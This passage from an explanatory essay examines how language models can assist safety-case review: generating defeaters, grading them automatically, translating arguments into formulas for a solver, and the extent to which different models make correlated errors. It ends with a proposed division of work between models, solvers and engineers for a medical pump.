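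This is the best evidence so far for using a model as a critic. But eight practitioners is a small sample, and counting defeaters gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. Some of Viger's collaborators work for Critical Systems Labs, which has since added the feature to its safety case software.

#### Can a program pick out the good ones?

A team that discards two-thirds of the suggestions would save time if software could rank them beforehand. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried this on the defeaters from Viger's study. Two experts had given each defeater three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for its account of what was wrong, where, and why it mattered. One defeater was that the effectiveness of a cruise control's "black box" radar was uncertain. It scored 1 for a vague statement of the problem, 0 for naming no particular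 claim, and 2 for explaining that nobody could predict how the system would fail.

The experts often disagreed. For the cruise control, they gave the same grade for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, which is about what chance would produce. Their best agreement on any part was moderate (0.44, where 1 is perfect).

Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, mostly on defeaters that the experts had graded alike, then tested them on defeaters where the experts had disagreed about at least one part. Their main result is an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The score can only be that high if a grade counts as correct when it matches either expert, which is easy to achieve. The published grade counts and agreement figures imply that a program that gave every defeater top marks would have matched at least one expert 93 per cent of the time.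 Measured against one expert at a time, the best overall classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

A company shouldn't let such a program hide low-scoring defeaters from its engineers, because the grades measure only how well someone has expressed a doubt. "Something seems wrong with the battery tests" would score badly even if it were the most important comment in the review.

### Translating the argument into logic

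A solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. To check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, engineers give the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no values satisfy them all, the conclusion follows. If the solver finds values that do, those values are a counterexample.

*Trusta*, by Chen, Deng and Du, describes a tool that uses a language model to write formulas and conventional solvers to check them. In a simple example, a system takes less than 1 second to process a request and less than 0.5 seconds to send the answer, and the claim is that it responds in under 2 seconds. The solver finds no counterexample. If sending may take up to 1.5 seconds, the solver finds a counterexample in which processing takes 0.9 seconds and sending takes 1.4, for a total of 2.3 seconds.

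Their main example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a warehouse and has to stop before it hits an obstacle. It travels at up to 1 metre per second, slows by at least 0.18 metres per second every second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and detects obstacles 3 metres away. Its longest stopping distance is therefore

1² ÷ (2 × 0.18) + 1 × 0.1 = 2.88 metres,

which is just short enough.

The solver at first rejected the argument because it found a counterexample in which the vehicle moved at minus 2 metres per second. The formulas only limited the speed to at most 1, so someone had to add that it must be positive. A human reader would have assumed this without noticing. The solver uses only the conditions it is given, which makes it useful for exposing unstated ones.

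But a solver can't detect a hazard that the formulas leave out. Before the researchers built this argument, GPT-4 had taken under two minutes to divide the goal of stopping safely into 23 smaller goals with 13 items of evidence. It left out the goods on top of the vehicle, which can slide off if the vehicle brakes too hard, and the researchers had to add them.

As with any formal proof, the premises may also be false. If the sensor cannot detect a dark pallet until it is 2 metres away, the vehicle may hit it even though the proof is valid.

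#### When the translation is wrong

The formulas also have to mean the same as the sentences they came from. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate 20 statements from the vehicle's argument. They marked 13 as logically correct, and only eight of those needed no changes. Current models would probably do better, but one of the errors shows why somebody should still check the translations.

The original statement gave the vehicle's maximum acceleration as 0.5 metres per second squared, which here limits how hard it brakes. GPT-3.5 wrote that the acceleration *equals* 0.5. If the vehicle braked at only 0.1, it would need 5 metres to stop. With the correct formula, the solver would find this case and reject the argument, but with GPT-3.5's formula it would check only braking at 0.5, which stops the vehicle in 1 metre, and would accept the argument.

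Contradictory formulas are worse. If the model also wrote that the braking equals 0.18, no value could satisfy both statements. The solver would then find no counterexample to any conclusion, including that the vehicle stops within a millimetre. Engineers should also use the solver to check whether all the premises can be true together.

This division of work makes sense for timing, distances, doses and other quantities, because the solver's part doesn't depend on trusting a language model. An engineer can read 20 short formulas beside 20 sentences in less than an hour. The division helps much less with a claim such as "nurses will notice the alarm", which would become a single true-or-false statement.

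### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. If a second model reviews them and misses 20 per cent of the errors, 20 wrong claims remain, or 2 per cent of the total. But the 20 per cent figure might come from a test that used errors planted by people. A reviewer trained by the same company on much the same data may make many of the same mistakes as the first model. If it misses 60 per cent of the first model's errors, 60 wrong claims remain, or 6 per cent. Multiplying the first model's error rate by a miss rate from a separate test would then understate the danger, as it would for a car's monitor that relies on the same speech recogniser as the model it checks.

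The 60 per cent figure is invented, but several studies have found that models tend to be wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time on one set of questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. Buying the reviewer from another supplier should therefore help, but it can't guarantee independence.

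More accurate models also made errors that were more alike. Two more accurate models will make fewer mistakes, but each may be less likely to detect the other's remaining mistakes.

A common remedy is to ask many models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent.

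At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time, so the figure would be weak support for collecting every model's objections instead of taking a vote. Collecting objections works only if an engineer can tell which ones are right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors that GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model made when forecasting the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

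If three forecasters are equally good and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3 of a single forecaster's squared error. That is 85 per cent for the three models, whose average *r* is 0.77, and 47 per cent for three people with an *r* of 0.2. So a second and third person improve a forecast far more than a second and third model do. The same may be true of safety reviews, although safety engineers who trained together may think more alike than forecasters do.

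None of these studies involved reviewing a safety argument. Finding a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, particularly if the reviewing model has documents that the first model was not given. A model that wrongly assumed the pump's monitor had its own sensor might notice that the sensor is shared when given the circuit drawing.

A company could measure how much the errors of its own two models overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable measure, in which each model answers every question five times. The measure pairs up the answers and discards the pairs in which both are right. The score depends on how many of the remaining pairs contain the same wrong answer twice. For a safety review, the company could instead collect errors that its engineers have caught in the drafting model's earlier work and count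 how many the reviewing model misses.

A model might also be too lenient with text in its own style. Yu and colleagues' test can't show whether this happens, because people wrote all four cases. Researchers could test it by having two models each write an argument with the same planted flaw and then review both arguments.

### What to give the model and what to keep

Viger argues that a mistaken defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence, so it leads to too much caution instead of danger. For a single objection this is mostly right, since an engineer may need only ten minutes to dismiss it. At that rate, if two-thirds of 100 objections are useless, dismissing them takes about 11 hours.

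An engineer who has answered 100 of the model's objections may still have false confidence that she has dealt with everything, even if none of them concerned the most important assumption. This risk is lower if she does a first review herself and only then uses the model, as the practitioners found useful.

Rohlinger and colleagues relay a point from Graydon's work that many generated "defeaters" are hazards or failure conditions, not flaws in reasoning, so a general search for them may not replace safety analysis. An inaccurate battery monitor, for example, belongs in the FMEA. If it first comes up when a model reviews the safety argument, the hazard analysis was poor, and engineers should repeat it instead of just adding a row. This is a good reason to keep the hazard analysis, but the model's suggestion is still just as useful to a team that had missed the problem.

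For the pump, the company could have an ordinary program check the structure of the argument. An engineer could read the formulas, and a solver could then check the claims about doses and times. The company's engineers would write their own defeaters before running models from two suppliers, and would give the models access to the test reports and drawings. The engineers would then answer every objection, including those that only one model raised.

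The assessor could use the objections too, but they shouldn't replace any of the 16 hours she spends looking for hazards herself. A model's review can't settle whether the pump is safe enough to sell. The models in Yu and colleagues' test didn't agree on how good an argument was, and none of them could have taken responsibility for the answer. Even if two models find nothing wrong with a claim that a patient's life depends on, the assessor still has to read the test report.
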